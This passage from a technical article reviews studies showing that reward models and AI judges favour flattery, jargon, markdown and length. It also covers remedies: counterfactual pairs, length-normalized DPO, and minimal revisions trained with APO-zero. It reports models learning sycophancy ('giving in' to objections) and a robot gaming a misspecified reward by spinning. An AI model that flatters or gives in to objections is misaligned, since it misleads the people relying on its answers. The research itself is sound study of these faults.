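Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured these preferences by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each, and asked three people to judge each pair of responses. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time on average. Reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of pairs. AI judges preferred the more flattering response in 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, whereas people did so in about half.

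A preference for formatting isn't always a mistake. The reward models chose lists almost 90 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models' choices differed from people's in only about 15 per cent of cases.

The researchers traced some of these preferences to the reward models' training comparisons. When only one of two responses contained jargon, human labelers had chosen that response 54.4 per cent of the time. For lists, they had done so 65.5 per cent of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The model had apparently learned a strong preference from a slight one in the data, much as the reaching robot learned to spin because of a slight weight on speed.

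Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown (headings, bold type and lists). He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. He used the same method to compare responses lengthened with padding against shorter ones.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
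|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people picked markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o picked it at least 73 per cent of the time. The samples are small and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer judges. But the old warning that AI judges prefer long answers no longer applies to all of them, and formatting now looks like the bigger problem.

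Irrelevant differences can have more serious consequences than too many bullet points. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the criteria that matter for safety. A learner trained on such labels could become both more long-winded and more dangerous.

### Remedies and what they cost

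A developer who knows which fault to worry about can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their accuracy on RewardBench held up. The method needs a rewriting model and, more awkwardly, a list of faults drawn up in advance. Few people would have listed giving in to objections as a fault when the data contained no objections.

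Mixing generators needs no such list, but it requires running many models and finding a way to rank responses across families, since size no longer indicates which response is better. Curci and colleagues ranked them by benchmark scores, which works only for tasks that benchmarks cover. A judge can rank responses on a wider range of tasks, but its own preferences affect the ranking. The judged pool in Olmo 3's data still raised the rate of giving in by 8.6 points, about a third of the increase from the size-based pairs. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected responses from models of similar sycophancy, which requires measuring sycophancy first.

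Length-normalized losses are nearly free. Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of a response, so the same change per token counts for more in a longer one. The normalized version replaces the term for each response with

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 50-token note and a 200-token note contribute 5 and 20 to the ordinary loss before multiplying by $\beta$, but 0.1 each to the normalized one. This removes an accident of arithmetic. It doesn't remove a preference for long responses from the labels, and it doesn't touch formatting or tone. Curci and colleagues used the normalized loss in every run, so their single pairs failed in spite of it. SimPO, which also averages over length, left Blank and colleagues'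 learner giving in 39.2 per cent of the time, more than DPO did.

#### Changing as little as possible

The most direct remedy is to make the two responses alike in everything but quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, improve each answer with as few changes as possible. They used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they built three other datasets on the same prompts, including one in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers from scratch.

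They trained the learner with several methods, including APO-zero, which pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down separately, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the two. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 saved checkpoints.

| Chosen over rejected | SFT on the chosen | DPO | APO-zero |
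|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the learner's answer | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the learner's | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Better of two learner answers, AI judge decides | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better of two answers from other models, AI judge decides | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 |

The second row is the clearest sign that irrelevant differences can do harm. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's answers improved the learner, and we can safely assume that most of them were better than the learner's own. But DPO made the learner worse when those answers were the chosen responses and the learner's own were the rejected ones. He et al. saw the same thing when every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one came from the learner.

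Revision turned that loss into a gain, but the gain was large only with APO-zero. With DPO, the revised pairs did worse than having a judge pick between two of the learner's own answers, which also share most of their habits. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the two methods were about equal with DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20 points, so the size of the advantage depends on the test. Every figure in the table comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates the results. When averaged over all 18, the gain of 7.65 falls to 2.93.

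DPO may benefit little from revised pairs because the two responses are so similar, and DPO can make both responses less likely when they are similar. In these runs, DPO first raised the probability of the chosen responses and later lowered it, while APO-zero kept it higher throughout.

Revisions also reflect the reviser's habits. In one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' examples, the learner miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number but also adds a line about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on the revised pairs lengthened the learner's answers by an average of about 500 characters with APO-zero and almost 1,000 with DPO. Stricter instructions to the reviser, such as to keep the length the same, might prevent some of this. The method also needs a model that can improve the learner's answers, so it loses the main advantage of weak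 pairs, which is that they don't require paying for a strong model.
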